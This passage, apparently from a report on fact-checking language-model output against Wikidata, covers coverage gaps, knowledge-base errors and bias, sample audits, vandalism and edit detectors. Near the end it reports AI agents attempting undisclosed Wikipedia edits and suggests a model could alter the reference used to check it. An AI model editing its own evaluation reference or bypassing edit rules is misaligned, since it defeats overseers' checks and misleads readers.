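| 60% | 60% | 27 of 50 | 17 | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| 40% | 59% | 18 of 50 | 17 | 30 of 410 (7.3%) |
| 20% | 58% | 9 of 50 | 17 | 40 of 420 (9.5%) |

From the first row to the last, the checker catches two-thirds fewer false claims, but overall coverage drops by only two percentage points, so a team that monitored only overall coverage would hardly notice. In the last row, about two in three flags are false alarms, and the undecided claims are almost twice as likely to be false as the average claim.

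### Reporting coverage

The easiest remedy is to publish coverage beside every accuracy score. In *LLMPEDIA*'s random sample, 97.1 percent of the claims that Wikipedia could settle were true. *LLMPEDIA* checked subjects missing from Wikipedia against selected websites, and 98.3 percent of the claims those sites could settle were true. But the share of claims with support was lower for these subjects, at 57.6 percent compared with 68.4 percent. Without the coverage figures, a reader might conclude that the model was more reliable on obscure subjects.

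Coverage also varies by model and topic, so a figure for one model may not apply to another. When three models each wrote 120,000 articles from the same starting point, only 7.3 percent of the subjects appeared in all three sets. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted 35.1 percent of the claims by Llama 3.3 70B, 12 percentage points more than for GPT-5-mini.

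A checker can report the reasons for its undecided verdicts with almost no extra work, since its lookup results already show whether it failed to find an item, a property or a statement. A team could use these reasons to see whether more data would help. Measuring the coverage of false claims takes much more work, because people first have to find false claims without using the knowledge base. If 5 percent of a model's claims are false, they must check about 1,000 claims to find 50.

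### Falling back on text

A checker can search text when the knowledge base has no answer, as the Munich hybrid did for almost a quarter of its claims. In the *LLMPEDIA* audit, the selected websites had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia and settled 58 percent of the claims about them. Adding those to the claims that Wikipedia settled would raise overall coverage from about 39 to 58 percent, which would still leave more than two-fifths of the claims unsettled.

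Text can also be used to check claims that don't fit a triple, if someone has written about them. In Full Fact's test, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window gave the right answer after the charity published its article. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after the fact-check was online.

Searching text relies on less reliable sources than a knowledge base and produces verdicts that are harder to audit. One Gemini model produced the claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and the links it gave as evidence led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. *LLMPEDIA* limited its search to 133 selected websites to avoid such pages, but a stricter list leaves more claims unsettled. A checker that searches text should save the passage it relied on and label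 the verdict as coming from text, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake it for a database match.

### Adding facts that software has extracted

ShallKnow, a system by Qudus and colleagues, turns text into extra triples before the check begins. For each entity in the claims, it collects the Wikipedia article and the articles linked from it. A language model condenses each article into a plain paragraph, and another program replaces pronouns with names. Two more programs then look for triples that use Wikidata's existing properties. If they find fewer than two triples for every three sentences, the language model looks for more and may create new properties, such as "married to".

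ShallKnow extracted 160,452 triples for 3,238 entities, but some duplicated existing Wikidata statements or broke Wikidata's rules. After these were filtered out, two experts checked 100 triples that used existing properties and judged 86 percent correct. They also checked 100 that used new properties and judged 89 percent correct. The extraction took about 85 hours on one server. At that speed, processing all 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles would take almost ten weeks, which is practical for a company but too slow for breaking news.

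The extra facts helped most with claims that were poorly connected in Wikidata. On one test set of such claims, the score of a path method called COPAAL rose from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.75. A score of 1 means that every true claim ranks above every false one. On another set, whose claims were already well connected in Wikidata, COPAAL's score rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. The test left out Knowledge Linker and its relational version because the researchers couldn't get them to run on such large graphs.

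ShallKnow raised the scores of true claims more than it lowered those of false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this because texts state truths more often than they deny falsehoods. In oversight, the added facts may therefore help more with confirming true claims than with catching errors. The test claims were also ready-made triples about entities already in Wikidata. Zhou and colleagues say that path methods commonly assume such input. ShallKnow would not help check claims about a person who has no Wikidata item.

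Errors among the added facts could also cause many false alarms in a direct lookup. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with equal coverage, suppose extracted facts raise that coverage from 60 to 80 percent. The checker can then look up 10 more false claims, of which it catches nine, and 190 more true ones. But if 12 percent of the extracted facts are wrong and each wrong one conflicts with a true claim, the checker raises about 23 more false alarms, plus five from its usual 3 percent error rate. In total, it catches 36 false claims instead of 27, while false alarms rise from 17 to 45.

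A checker can avoid most of this harm by keeping extracted facts separate from Wikidata's own statements. When an extracted fact conflicts with a claim, a person or another program should read the original sentence before the checker returns "contradicted". With these numbers, that would mean reading about 37 sentences to catch nine more falsehoods.

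## Errors and bias in the knowledge base

Wikidata's statements can also be wrong. Some people falsify them deliberately, and editors misread sources or leave outdated values in place. Import scripts can repeat one mistake many times. A script that confuses day-first and month-first dates, for example, could store April 3 as March 4 on thousands of items.

Estimates of how many facts in a knowledge base are wrong vary widely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) used two sets of facts that people had already reviewed. The reviewers had accepted 99 percent of 1,386 facts from YAGO but 85 percent of 9,344 facts from a 2015 version of DBpedia. The YAGO set covers 16 properties and the DBpedia set covers 1,092, which may explain part of the gap. Neither figure applies directly to Wikidata.

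Even a low error rate in the knowledge base matters when the model under test is good, because a wrong stored value contradicts a true claim. If the model and the knowledge base each get 5 percent of birthplaces wrong, independently, almost half of the "contradicted" verdicts are mistakes. If a better model gets only 1 percent wrong and the knowledge base is unchanged, about five in six are mistakes. So a contradiction is good evidence against a model only if the knowledge base is clearly more accurate than the model on that kind of fact.

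### Do the cited sources support the statements?

Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages*, checked samples of sources in six languages, using scripts for some and paid online workers for the rest. They called a source relevant if it supported the statement it was cited for, and authoritative if it came from a publisher that Wikipedia's rules treat as reliable. About 92 percent of the sources were relevant, but only 67 percent were authoritative. That share was 95 percent for Dutch and 91 percent for English, but 52 percent for Japanese, where many sources were Wikipedia articles.

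Subject matter accounts for much of these differences. Over 83 percent of the English sources came from academic and scientific publishers, many of them biology databases, while the Dutch sources came mostly from museums and other cultural institutions. The high English score therefore indicates little about the sources for a politician's date of birth.

The relevance of a source also varies with how the editor recorded it. Links to the Wikipedia article a value was imported from were relevant 98 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for direct web links. When the editor named a work with "stated in" but gave no link or identifier, the figure was only 26 percent. Some of those works may well support their statements, but a reader who cannot find the right page cannot check. The high figure for Wikipedia links is little evidence that the values are correct, because a copied value naturally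 matches the page it came from.

More recent measurements don't show much improvement. *RQSS*, a system that scores Wikidata's sources automatically, gave them an average of 0.58 out of 1. The sources did well on working links and secure connections and worse on completeness and verifiability. The score mostly reflects form, because someone has to read a page to judge whether it supports a statement. *RQSS* also reported in 2022 that more than 73 percent of statements had a source, and Shen and colleagues later found about the same share, 72 percent.

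The program *ProVe* attempts this reading. It extracts the text of the cited page, turns the statement into a sentence, picks the five most relevant passages and estimates whether they support the statement. Its developers tested it on 416 statements and their sources, taken from March 2022 data and spread evenly over 32 groups of websites.

ProVe's 79.4 percent accuracy in telling supporting pages from the rest is less impressive than it sounds. The developers tested rival systems on part of the data, where 158 of 183 pages supported their statements, so a program that always answered "supported" would be 86.3 percent accurate. One rival, HybridFC, got exactly that score, and its other results show that it gave the same answer every time. ProVe's 87.5 percent accuracy on pages that state the fact in ordinary sentences is better evidence of its ability, because that test had a more even mix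 of pages. Its average F1 across the two classes was also higher there, at 82.9 percent compared with 57.4 percent on the full set.

ProVe also needed people to choose a clearer property name for about 30 percent of the statements before the sentences made sense, and to correct almost 8 percent by hand. The program ignores qualifiers, so a page about Marie Curie's physics prize could count as support for a statement with the wrong year. Even people had trouble judging passages out of context. Online workers who saw only ProVe's five passages decided that 24 sets refuted their statements, but the developers, who read the whole pages, found only two refutations.

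A team could still use a program like ProVe to sort the sources behind the few "contradicted" verdicts and have a person read the pages that don't seem to support the stored value.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Wikipedia, the source of many Wikidata values and nearly all of DBpedia, sometimes contradicts itself. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English edition. Their program, CLAIRE, searched the other articles for conflicting passages and flagged 44 facts. People confirmed a conflict for 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99 percent confidence. CLAIRE may have missed conflicts among the other 656, so the true rate may be higher.

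One conflict concerns when François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault. He received the title in 1515, but a table in another article dates it to 1492, the year of his birth. An editor may have entered his birth year by mistake.

The 3.3 percent measures conflicting facts, not errors. If one side of each conflict is right, only about half of those facts are wrong. But the method can't detect an error that no other article contradicts. Semnani and colleagues also publish rates by subject, from 5.6 percent for mathematics to 17.7 percent for history. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3 percent, so at most they suggest which subjects are worse.

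In a separate collection of 331 conflicts, 55 percent involved numbers. In 42 percent of those, the numbers differed by one, often one year. A one-year difference between a model's claim and a stored date is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong. The checker should look for a second source before it returns "contradicted".

Such conflicts also affect the tests used to evaluate checkers. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, 7.3 percent of the claims labeled "supported" conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. A checker that finds the conflicting passage may be marked wrong.

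### Who and what Wikidata describes well

Volunteers choose what to add to Wikidata. *WikiBias*, by Stranisci, Lai and colleagues, cites earlier research showing that the editors of Wikimedia's projects are disproportionately Western white men.

Women make up 28.7 percent of the people in Wikidata who have a stated gender, according to Kronk's 2026 count. An earlier study, Zhang and Terveen's *Quantifying the Gap*, put women at less than 22 percent of the items about people. Kronk's count leaves out people with no stated gender, which raises the percentage, so the two figures don't necessarily show progress.

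Zhang and Terveen asked whether editors cause Wikidata's gender gap or whether it reflects bias outside Wikidata. The remedy depends on the answer, because if old biographical dictionaries left women out, importing more of them will widen the gap even if the person importing them is fair-minded.

The geographic imbalance is also large. Western Europe and North America have roughly a tenth of the world's population but account for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data. People born in rural areas are underrepresented too. *Filling in the Blanks* reviews research finding that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western artworks. The review reports that readers' interests don't fully explain the imbalance in citizenship.

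Gender and geographic gaps in a knowledge base are hard to separate. *Filling in the Blanks* describes a study of members of the European Parliament in which apparent gender differences in Wikidata's descriptions had more to do with the members' countries than with their gender. A team that measures only one kind of gap may attribute it to the wrong cause.

Wikidata also covers languages unevenly. Eleven languages account for half of its content, and Kronk found non-English descriptions on only 18.2 percent of the items about people. A linker needs descriptions to tell apart people who share a name, so one that works only in Swahili may find the right person's item but have no text to identify it by.

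The imbalance extends beyond people. *DivinWD* (2026), a dataset of 1.2 million scholarly articles in Wikidata, documents systematic biases in which publications Wikidata covers and distortions caused by the technical systems behind the data.

### How gaps lead to unequal checking

Stranisci and colleagues measured how often Wikidata links a writer to another person, for example as a spouse, child or influence. They studied about 106,000 writers with English Wikipedia articles and compared "Western" writers with those they call "Transnational". The second group is mostly people born in former colonies that are poorer or whose passports allow less travel, and ethnic minorities in Western countries. The classification is rough and counts the Italian novelist Italo Calvino as Transnational, presumably because he was born in Cuba.

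The researchers then used software to extract more links from the Wikipedia articles.

| Group | Writers with at least one link, before | After | Share of all links, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 27% | 81% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Western women | 30% | 83% | 25.6% | 20.5% |
| Transnational men | 17% | 73% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Transnational women | 19% | 74% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Before the extraction, the knowledge base had no information about the family or influences of 70 percent of Western women and 81 percent of Transnational women. A checker would therefore return "undecided" for most such claims about women in either group, and more often for Transnational women.

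The extraction helped every group. Western women's share of the links fell by 5.1 points, but their number of links rose about thirtyfold because the total grew from 63,000 to 2.6 million. For checking, the number of people with usable facts matters more than a group's share of the total, but the kind of fact matters too. The most common extracted relation was "married" for Western women and "wrote" for Western men, so a checker using these links could settle more claims about women's marriages than about their work.

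Unequal coverage can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about each of two groups and gets 50 wrong for the first and 80 wrong for the second. If the knowledge base covers 30 percent of the false claims about the first group and 18 percent of those about the second, even a perfect matching method finds 15 errors for the first group and about 14 for the second. A team that compares these counts will conclude that the model is about equally accurate for both groups, although its error rate is 60 percent higher for the second.

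Reporting coverage separately for each group would expose the problem, but Wikidata often lacks the data needed to identify the groups. It lists an ethnic group for barely 1 percent of the people it covers, so a team that wants to compare ethnic groups must get the labels elsewhere.

### Disputed facts and the categories behind them

Some bias lies in the properties and classes themselves. Wikidata has one property called "sex or gender", so a checker can't tell from the property alone which of the two a statement describes. *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective* (2024) examines such design choices in Wikidata alongside the category system of the Catalan Wikipedia.

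Occupations pose a similar problem. Stranisci and colleagues found that Wikidata counts Ronald Reagan and the model Gisele Bündchen as writers because each has published a book. A checker would mark "Bündchen is a writer" as supported only because Wikidata's editors apply the word broadly.

Borders are harder still, because a plain "country" property doesn't distinguish legal sovereignty from actual control. Suppose Wikidata's item for Sevastopol, a city in Crimea, contained these two invented statements:

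| Country | Rank | Qualifiers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Preferred | None | A United Nations resolution |
| Russia | Normal | Since 2014; disputed by Ukraine | A Russian law |

A query for the direct property returns only Ukraine. The checker then marks "Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as supported and "Sevastopol is in Russia" as contradicted, without showing that the location is disputed. If an editor swapped the ranks, both verdicts would flip, even though neither source had changed.

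The checker is arguably at fault here, since Wikidata includes both positions. Amaral and colleagues explain that Wikidata deliberately lets conflicting statements coexist, as long as each has a source, to record a diversity of views and avoid the edit wars that occur on Wikipedia. Editors can then argue about whether a source is reliable instead of which position is true. A checker that reads only the preferred statement ignores the other positions and presents the editors' choice of rank as a fact.

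The checker should instead retrieve every statement that is not deprecated and look at the dates. A statement naming a former mayor has an end date, so the checker can safely prefer the current mayor. If two incompatible values have sources and cover the same period, the claim should stay undecided, and the reader should see both statements. The second statement does support a claim that names its authority, such as "Russian law treats Sevastopol as part of Russia".

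This approach works only if someone has added the rival statement, and editors who might do so are scarcest for the regions that Wikidata covers least. A rival statement can also have a source and still not be worth showing. The statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya could cite a book that says so, and a checker that treated it as a serious rival would give a conspiracy theory equal standing. A person has to decide which kinds of source count for borders, nationality and similar subjects, and should write the rule down before seeing the model's answers.

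### Language models as judges of the knowledge base

People can't review more than a billion statements, so Shami and colleagues built a benchmark called FactCheck to test whether language models can. They asked five models whether each of 13,530 statements was true, first without outside sources and then with passages from a web search. Besides the YAGO and DBpedia statements, they used 2,800 from FactBench, a dataset whose false statements researchers made by altering true ones.

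The table gives the range of F1 scores across the five models. The score for false facts measures how well a model finds errors in the knowledge base.

| Dataset | Share of facts that are true | F1 on true facts, from memory | F1 on false facts, from memory | F1 on true facts, with web | F1 on false facts, with web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.52–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.80–0.90 |
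| DBpedia | 85% | 0.56–0.85 | 0.29–0.36 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.42–0.82 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.02–0.03 |

When given web passages, the models did well on FactBench's artificial errors. They did much worse on the real errors in DBpedia and were almost useless on YAGO, where only about 14 of the 1,386 facts are wrong.

The scores Shami and colleagues report for YAGO suggest a bias toward rejecting facts, although they attribute the result to a bias toward calling facts true. To score 0.42 on the true facts from memory, Qwen2.5 must have rejected almost three-quarters of them. Even the best model on this set, Mistral with web passages, must have rejected roughly 90 true facts, several times the number of real errors. Deleting every fact these models rejected would therefore have made YAGO worse.

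Four of the five models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o mini, so the best models of late 2026 would surely do much better. But the rarity of errors is a problem for them too. If 1 percent of the facts are wrong, and a judge catches 90 percent of the errors and rejects only 1 percent of the true facts, more than half of the facts it rejects are still true.

Having the four small models vote made the results steadier but did not consistently beat the best single model. The models tended to be right and wrong about the same facts. They agreed more often when given web passages, with tied votes on 6 to 9 percent of facts instead of 14 to 26 percent. Some of that agreement may come from reading the same pages.

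Another approach is to forbid the model from using its own knowledge. In Adam and Kliegr's *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), a model confirms a statement only if a supplied passage directly proves it. On 1,719 true and 1,719 false biomedical statements, its confirmations had a precision of 88 percent and a recall of 44 percent, which means it confirmed about 760 true statements and 100 false ones.

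Those results are more useful than they look, because most statements in a real knowledge base are true. If 950 of 1,000 statements were true and the model performed as before, it would confirm about 418 true statements and only three false ones, so a confirmation would be strong evidence that a statement is true. The 579 statements it failed to confirm would include just 47 errors, so the lack of a confirmation would be only a slight reason for doubt.

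The supporting page still has to be independent. In one of Adam and Kliegr's examples, the model confirms that Václav Havel, the former Czech president, received the Concordia Prize. The evidence is a list of awards on an astrology website, which may well have copied it from Wikidata or Wikipedia. Shami and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from their search results when testing DBpedia facts, but this kind of filter doesn't remove copies on other sites.

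### When a model repairs its own reference

If language models correct the knowledge base, it gradually becomes a record of what those models say. Suppose a model and a knowledge base each have the wrong birthplace for 50 of the same 1,000 people, and their errors are independent. Both would be wrong for two or three people, only the model for about 48, and only the knowledge base for about another 48.

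Comparing the two sources turns up about 95 disagreements, which a person could investigate. Suppose the model instead resolves them all by replacing the knowledge base's entries with its own answers. This corrects 48 errors in the knowledge base and introduces 48 new ones. The knowledge base is no more accurate than before, but it now agrees with the model about all 1,000 people, so the check finds no mistakes in the model's answers.

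A better model creates the same difficulty. If it is wrong about only 20 people, its edits reduce the errors in Wikidata from 50 to 20, which is good for readers. But those 20 are the model's own errors, so checking the model against Wikidata will no longer reveal them. Wikidata also becomes less useful for checking other models, because models tend to share mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

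Human review helps if the reviewer looks for evidence and doesn't just approve the model's suggestion. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced Wikipedia editors a browser extension that uses CLAIRE to highlight possible conflicts. With it, the editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour than with ordinary tools, including search engines and chatbots. The study was small and used articles the researchers knew to contain several inconsistencies. The editors still decided what was wrong, which mattered because almost half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were not conflicts.

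Anyone who uses a model to repair Wikidata should require a source outside Wikimedia's projects, have a person read that source, and name the model in the edit summary. A checker could then exclude values that a model changed, or use a snapshot of Wikidata from before those edits. At present, it can do this only for edits that people have labeled as a model's.

Reviewing disagreements also misses errors that the model and the knowledge base share. To find those, people have to check statements chosen without using a model.

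### Auditing a random sample

A team can estimate the error rate of its reference without checking the whole of it. The number of statements it needs is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.2

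so the team needs 457 statements. The size of the knowledge base hardly matters. A margin of one point would take 1,825 statements. With no idea of the error rate, the team should set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample, 2,401 for a margin of two points. ProVe's developers used the same reasoning to arrive at a minimum of 385 sources for a margin of five points.

The audit could go as follows:

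1. **Define the population.** The team lists the statements that its checker consulted over, say, the past month, all from one snapshot. A sample from the whole of Wikidata would consist largely of facts about scholarly articles.
2. **Draw the sample.** Software picks 457 statements at random and saves the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. It should pick single statements and not whole items, because one bad import can affect many statements on the same item.
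3. **Find independent evidence.** Two reviewers separately look up each fact in a source that did not copy it from Wikidata or Wikipedia. They should not see a language model's verdict first.
4. **Classify the result.** The reviewers mark each statement as correct, wrong, outdated, disputed or impossible to verify. They record separately whether the cited source supports it. A third person settles disagreements.
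5. **Report the rate and its margin.** If 23 of the 457 statements are wrong or outdated, the error rate is 5 percent, and the true rate probably lies between 3 and 7 percent.

The report should count statements that nobody can verify separately. If there were 20 of them in this example, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 5 to 9.4 percent, depending on how many of them were false. Leaving them out would make the knowledge base look more accurate on obscure subjects, where it may be least accurate.

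Shami and colleagues note that an expert can need several minutes to verify a single fact. At five minutes each, checking 457 statements takes one reviewer about 38 hours, or 76 hours of combined work if two reviewers check every statement. A team can reduce the work by having people check only what a program flags, as Semnani and colleagues did, but this gives only a minimum count of conflicts. Reviewers should also check some of the facts that the program passed, to estimate how many conflicts it missed. If they had checked 100 of the 656 facts that CLAIRE passed and found conflicts in two, the estimate for all 700 facts would have risen from 23 conflicts to about 36, or 5.1 percent.

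A single sample of 457 statements is too small to compare groups. If only 40 of the statements concern African politicians, the margin of error for that group is almost seven points, even at a 5 percent error rate. A team that wants a two-point margin for each of four regions needs 457 statements from each, or 1,828 in all. Even then, the margin on the difference between two regions is about 2.8 points, so the team could not reliably tell an error rate of 5 percent from one of 7 percent.

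When reviewers find an error, they should correct it in Wikidata, cite their source and look for other errors from the same import. They should leave the audited snapshot unchanged, because the measured error rate applies only to that version.

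## Vandalism and self-interested edits

Some errors in Wikidata are deliberate. Auditing a random sample estimates the overall error rate, but someone who wants a particular verdict from a fact-checking system may need to change only one statement.

Using Wikidata to check chatbots makes false edits more rewarding. Such an edit is free, takes a minute, and already misleads people who read the item. If a developer checks a chatbot against Wikidata, the edit also makes the checker pass the false claim and flag the true one whenever the subject comes up. If the developer also trains the model on the checker's verdicts, the model may retain the false claim long after editors have removed it from Wikidata.

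Vandals already seem to target items that affect widely seen pages. In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015) categorized the 1,000 items that were vandalized most often. Thirteen percent were technical items that help generate important Wikipedia pages, compared with 8 percent of the 1,000 items that were edited most overall. Vandals would otherwise have little interest in such items.

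### Pranks, promotion and politics

In October 2017, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, named the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem (Segarra, 2017, *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*). *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Pintscher and colleagues, 2025) traces the answer to a prank edit on Bulgaria's Wikidata item. A person would recognize the prank immediately, but a checker using that item would have marked the real anthem, "Mila Rodino", as contradicted.

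Promotional edits are harder to notice than vandalism. In 2019 the clothing company The North Face and its advertising agency put photographs featuring its products into Wikipedia articles about outdoor destinations, hoping to place them high in Google's image results. The company apologized and ended the campaign.

It is easier for a subject to qualify for an entry in Wikidata than in Wikipedia. According to Wikidata's introduction to items, a subject needs to meet only one of three conditions: it has a page on another Wikimedia site, it is clearly identifiable and "serious and publicly available references" describe it, or other items need it for structural reasons. Wikipedia expects independent sources to have covered a subject in some depth. Wikidata's looser criteria improve coverage by admitting many of the obscure people and places that chatbots mention, but they also admit people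 who want to advertise themselves.

Publicity firms know this. Notabilias' *A Wikidata entry is not a Wikipedia article* (2026) describes a founder whose Google profile box drew on a Wikidata item that cited only his own company's website. The firm adds that an agency can build an item for almost anyone in an afternoon. This is the firm's own anecdote, so it shows what publicists think they can do, not how often they do it. Everything-PR's *How Do Brands Get a Wikidata Entry?* (2026) is more careful, advising brands to meet one of the three conditions and cite a source for every statement. But the site files the article under "Generative Engine Optimization", the trade's term for getting clients into AI-generated answers.

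Political editing can involve many accounts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, describes a group of accounts that targeted candidates before the US midterm elections. In September 2026 one account rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona. It deleted a description of Shah as a moderate and added material linking him to socialists. The changes stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, during which the page received about 10,800 views. Administrators blocked that account and 12 others, partly because some shared devices and locations. Nine of the accounts had together made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races in the ten weeks before the election.

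Some of the added material was literally true, such as the statement that Shah's opponents had called him a socialist, so a check for false statements would have passed it. These edits were on Wikipedia. Wikidata has less prose to slant, but an editor can still slant an entry there by choosing which memberships to list or which disputed value to prefer.

AI agents are another possible source of unwanted edits. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and community approval it requires of bots. The edits did not appear on the site, and some seemed intended to fetch data from other websites through a citation tool rather than to change facts. Still, a model might be able to alter the reference used to check it.

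### Finding bad edits automatically

Volunteers can't read every edit. In 2017 people made over 6,000 edits an hour to Wikidata, of which 0.1 to 0.2 percent were malicious, according to *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017). That is about 6 to 12 bad edits an hour. A detector that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good edits would raise about 300 false alarms an hour and find at most 11 bad edits.

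The paper describes the winning entry in a contest at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, by the organizers Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), describes a dataset of 82 million human edits made to Wikidata between 2012 and 2016. The organizers labeled about 198,000 of these as vandalism because trusted editors had undone them with "rollback", a button meant for reverting vandalism. In a manual review of 1,000 such edits, 86 percent really were vandalism.

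Five teams submitted programs that scored edits in the order they arrived. The programs used features of the edit, such as swear words, odd characters and rare values, and of its context, such as the editor's location and the item's history. The winner had an AUC of 0.947, which is the probability that it scores a random act of vandalism above a random legitimate edit. But at the standard cutoff it caught only 26 percent of the vandalism, and 32 percent of its flags were wrong.

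The programs did worse on statements, where a fact-checker needs them most, than on text. The winner's AUC was 0.921 on statements and links to Wikipedia, compared with 0.997 on labels and descriptions. Vandalized text often contains bad words or strange capitalization, whereas a false statement can look normal. The winner also did worse on edits by registered users (0.820) than on those by unregistered users (0.938).

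A user's good reputation could also cause the programs to miss bad edits. On one day in June 2016, a respected user with an automatic editing tool made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits, which accounted for almost 12 percent of the labeled vandalism in the test. Without them, the winner's AUC would have been 0.988. The user may have made an honest mistake, but an attacker who took over a trusted account could exploit the same weakness.

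The labels also leave out vandalism that nobody rolled back. In the 2015 study, a reviewer found 11 cases of vandalism among 1,000 edits that had not been rolled back. Heindorf and colleagues extrapolated this to about 800,000 missed cases by 2016, four times the number they had labeled. An estimate based on 11 edits could easily be off by a factor of two, and later editors may have fixed many of the cases in other ways. But the estimate suggests that a detector trained on rollbacks learns mostly from the vandalism that is easiest to notice.

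### False alarms against new editors

Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*, found that a leading detector scored harmless edits by anonymous users 311 times as high, on average, as harmless edits by registered users. In one example, an anonymous user and a registered user each added the same place of death for the German politician Guido Westerwelle, and the anonymous user's edit scored 900 times higher.

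Anonymity helps identify vandalism. In the data used to develop the detectors, 9 percent of anonymous edits were vandalism, compared with 0.03 percent of registered users' edits. But the other 91 percent of anonymous edits were not vandalism, and newcomers whose edits are undone are more likely to leave. Human reviewers were also biased against anonymous editors. Of 145 harmless edits they wrongly undid, 103 were anonymous, compared with about 17 if they had treated anonymous and registered users equally.

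The researchers built a detector that used no information about the editor, which cut the ratio from 311 to 11.9. It still ranked edits well, with an AUC of 0.963 on a subset of the contest data, although it was less suited to undoing edits automatically. Driving newcomers away eventually harms fact-checking, because Wikidata relies on them to fill its gaps, especially in the languages and regions with the fewest editors.

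### A detector built on a language model

Graph2Text, a 2025 detector by Trokhymovych and colleagues, analyzes the content of an edit more closely. It turns each change, such as someone replacing Bulgaria's anthem with "Despacito", into a line of text. A small multilingual language model scores the text, and a second program combines that score with information about the editor and the edit.

The researchers used 4.8 million human edits from September 2021 to September 2023 and kept the last three months for testing. They counted an edit as bad if someone had reverted it, after removing edit wars and cases where users had reverted themselves. Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.859 for ORES, the system then in use at Wikidata. The table shows how many edits volunteers would have to review to find a given share of the bad ones.

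| Share of bad edits found | Edits to review with ORES | Edits to review with Graph2Text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% | 9% |
| 99% | 55% | 29% |

At 6,000 human edits an hour, reviewing 9 percent means checking about 13,000 edits a day, and reviewing 29 percent means about 42,000. Finding the last tenth of the bad edits takes more than twice as much work as finding the first nine-tenths. Graph2Text's lead was smaller on 755 edits that an experienced editor had judged. There, finding 99 percent of the bad edits meant reviewing 30 percent of all the edits instead of 41 percent.

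Graph2Text flagged anonymous users' edits 4.4 times as often as registered users', compared with 5.7 times for ORES. Part of the difference is justified, because anonymous users make more bad edits. A version that ignored who made each edit lowered the ratio to 2.1, but its AUC fell to 0.876.

Graph2Text's text conversion leaves out changes to qualifiers and ranks, which is a serious limitation for fact-checking. An editor could reverse a checker's verdict by marking a different value as "preferred", and the language model would receive no text showing the change.

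The model is also small by current standards. Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, including those by bots, and Wikimedia's servers for such models had no graphics processors, which ruled out most large language models. A fact-checking team needs to examine only changes to statements that its checker uses, so it could have a much stronger model read the cited source for each change.

### Delay and freshness

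Most vandalism is short-lived. Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2009), estimated that editors removed half of the vandalism on English Wikipedia within four minutes, but that a tenth lasted for months or years. That study was small and old, and Wikidata may differ. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that vandalism on Wikidata lasts more than twice as long in non-English text as in English text.

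Two incidents with Siri show the risks of using data that is too fresh or too old. iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* describes Siri showing an obscene picture in place of Donald Trump's portrait while editors fought over the Wikipedia article for about two hours. Delaying data updates by a day would have avoided this. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* reports that Siri gave a racist answer to "What is an Indian?", apparently because it was using a stored copy of a Wikipedia edit from June 2017. Fresher data would have removed the answer sooner.

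A snapshot preserves any vandalism present when it is taken. If a false edit lasts two hours, a monthly snapshot taken at a random moment has a 1 in 360 chance of including it. If it does, a checker that uses the snapshot will repeat the falsehood for 720 hours, so the average exposure is still two hours. The delay helps only if the checker looks at what happened after the edit.

A checker can use a waiting period to guard against vandalism and self-interested edits. It keeps using the old value until the new one has stayed in place for a set number of days. If editors undo the change after that, the checker returns to the old value at once.

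Suppose vandals make ten false edits a month to statements about mayors. Five last an hour, four last three days and one lasts 17 days, about as long as the rewrite of Shah's page. Ten new mayors also take office each month. Suppose birthplaces get the same false edits but only one genuine correction a month. The table adds up the days on which the checker uses a wrong or outdated value because of these changes.

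| Waiting period | From false edits | Mayors: from late updates | Mayors: total | Birthplaces: from late updates | Birthplaces: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| 1 day | 24 | 10 | 34 | 1 | 25 |
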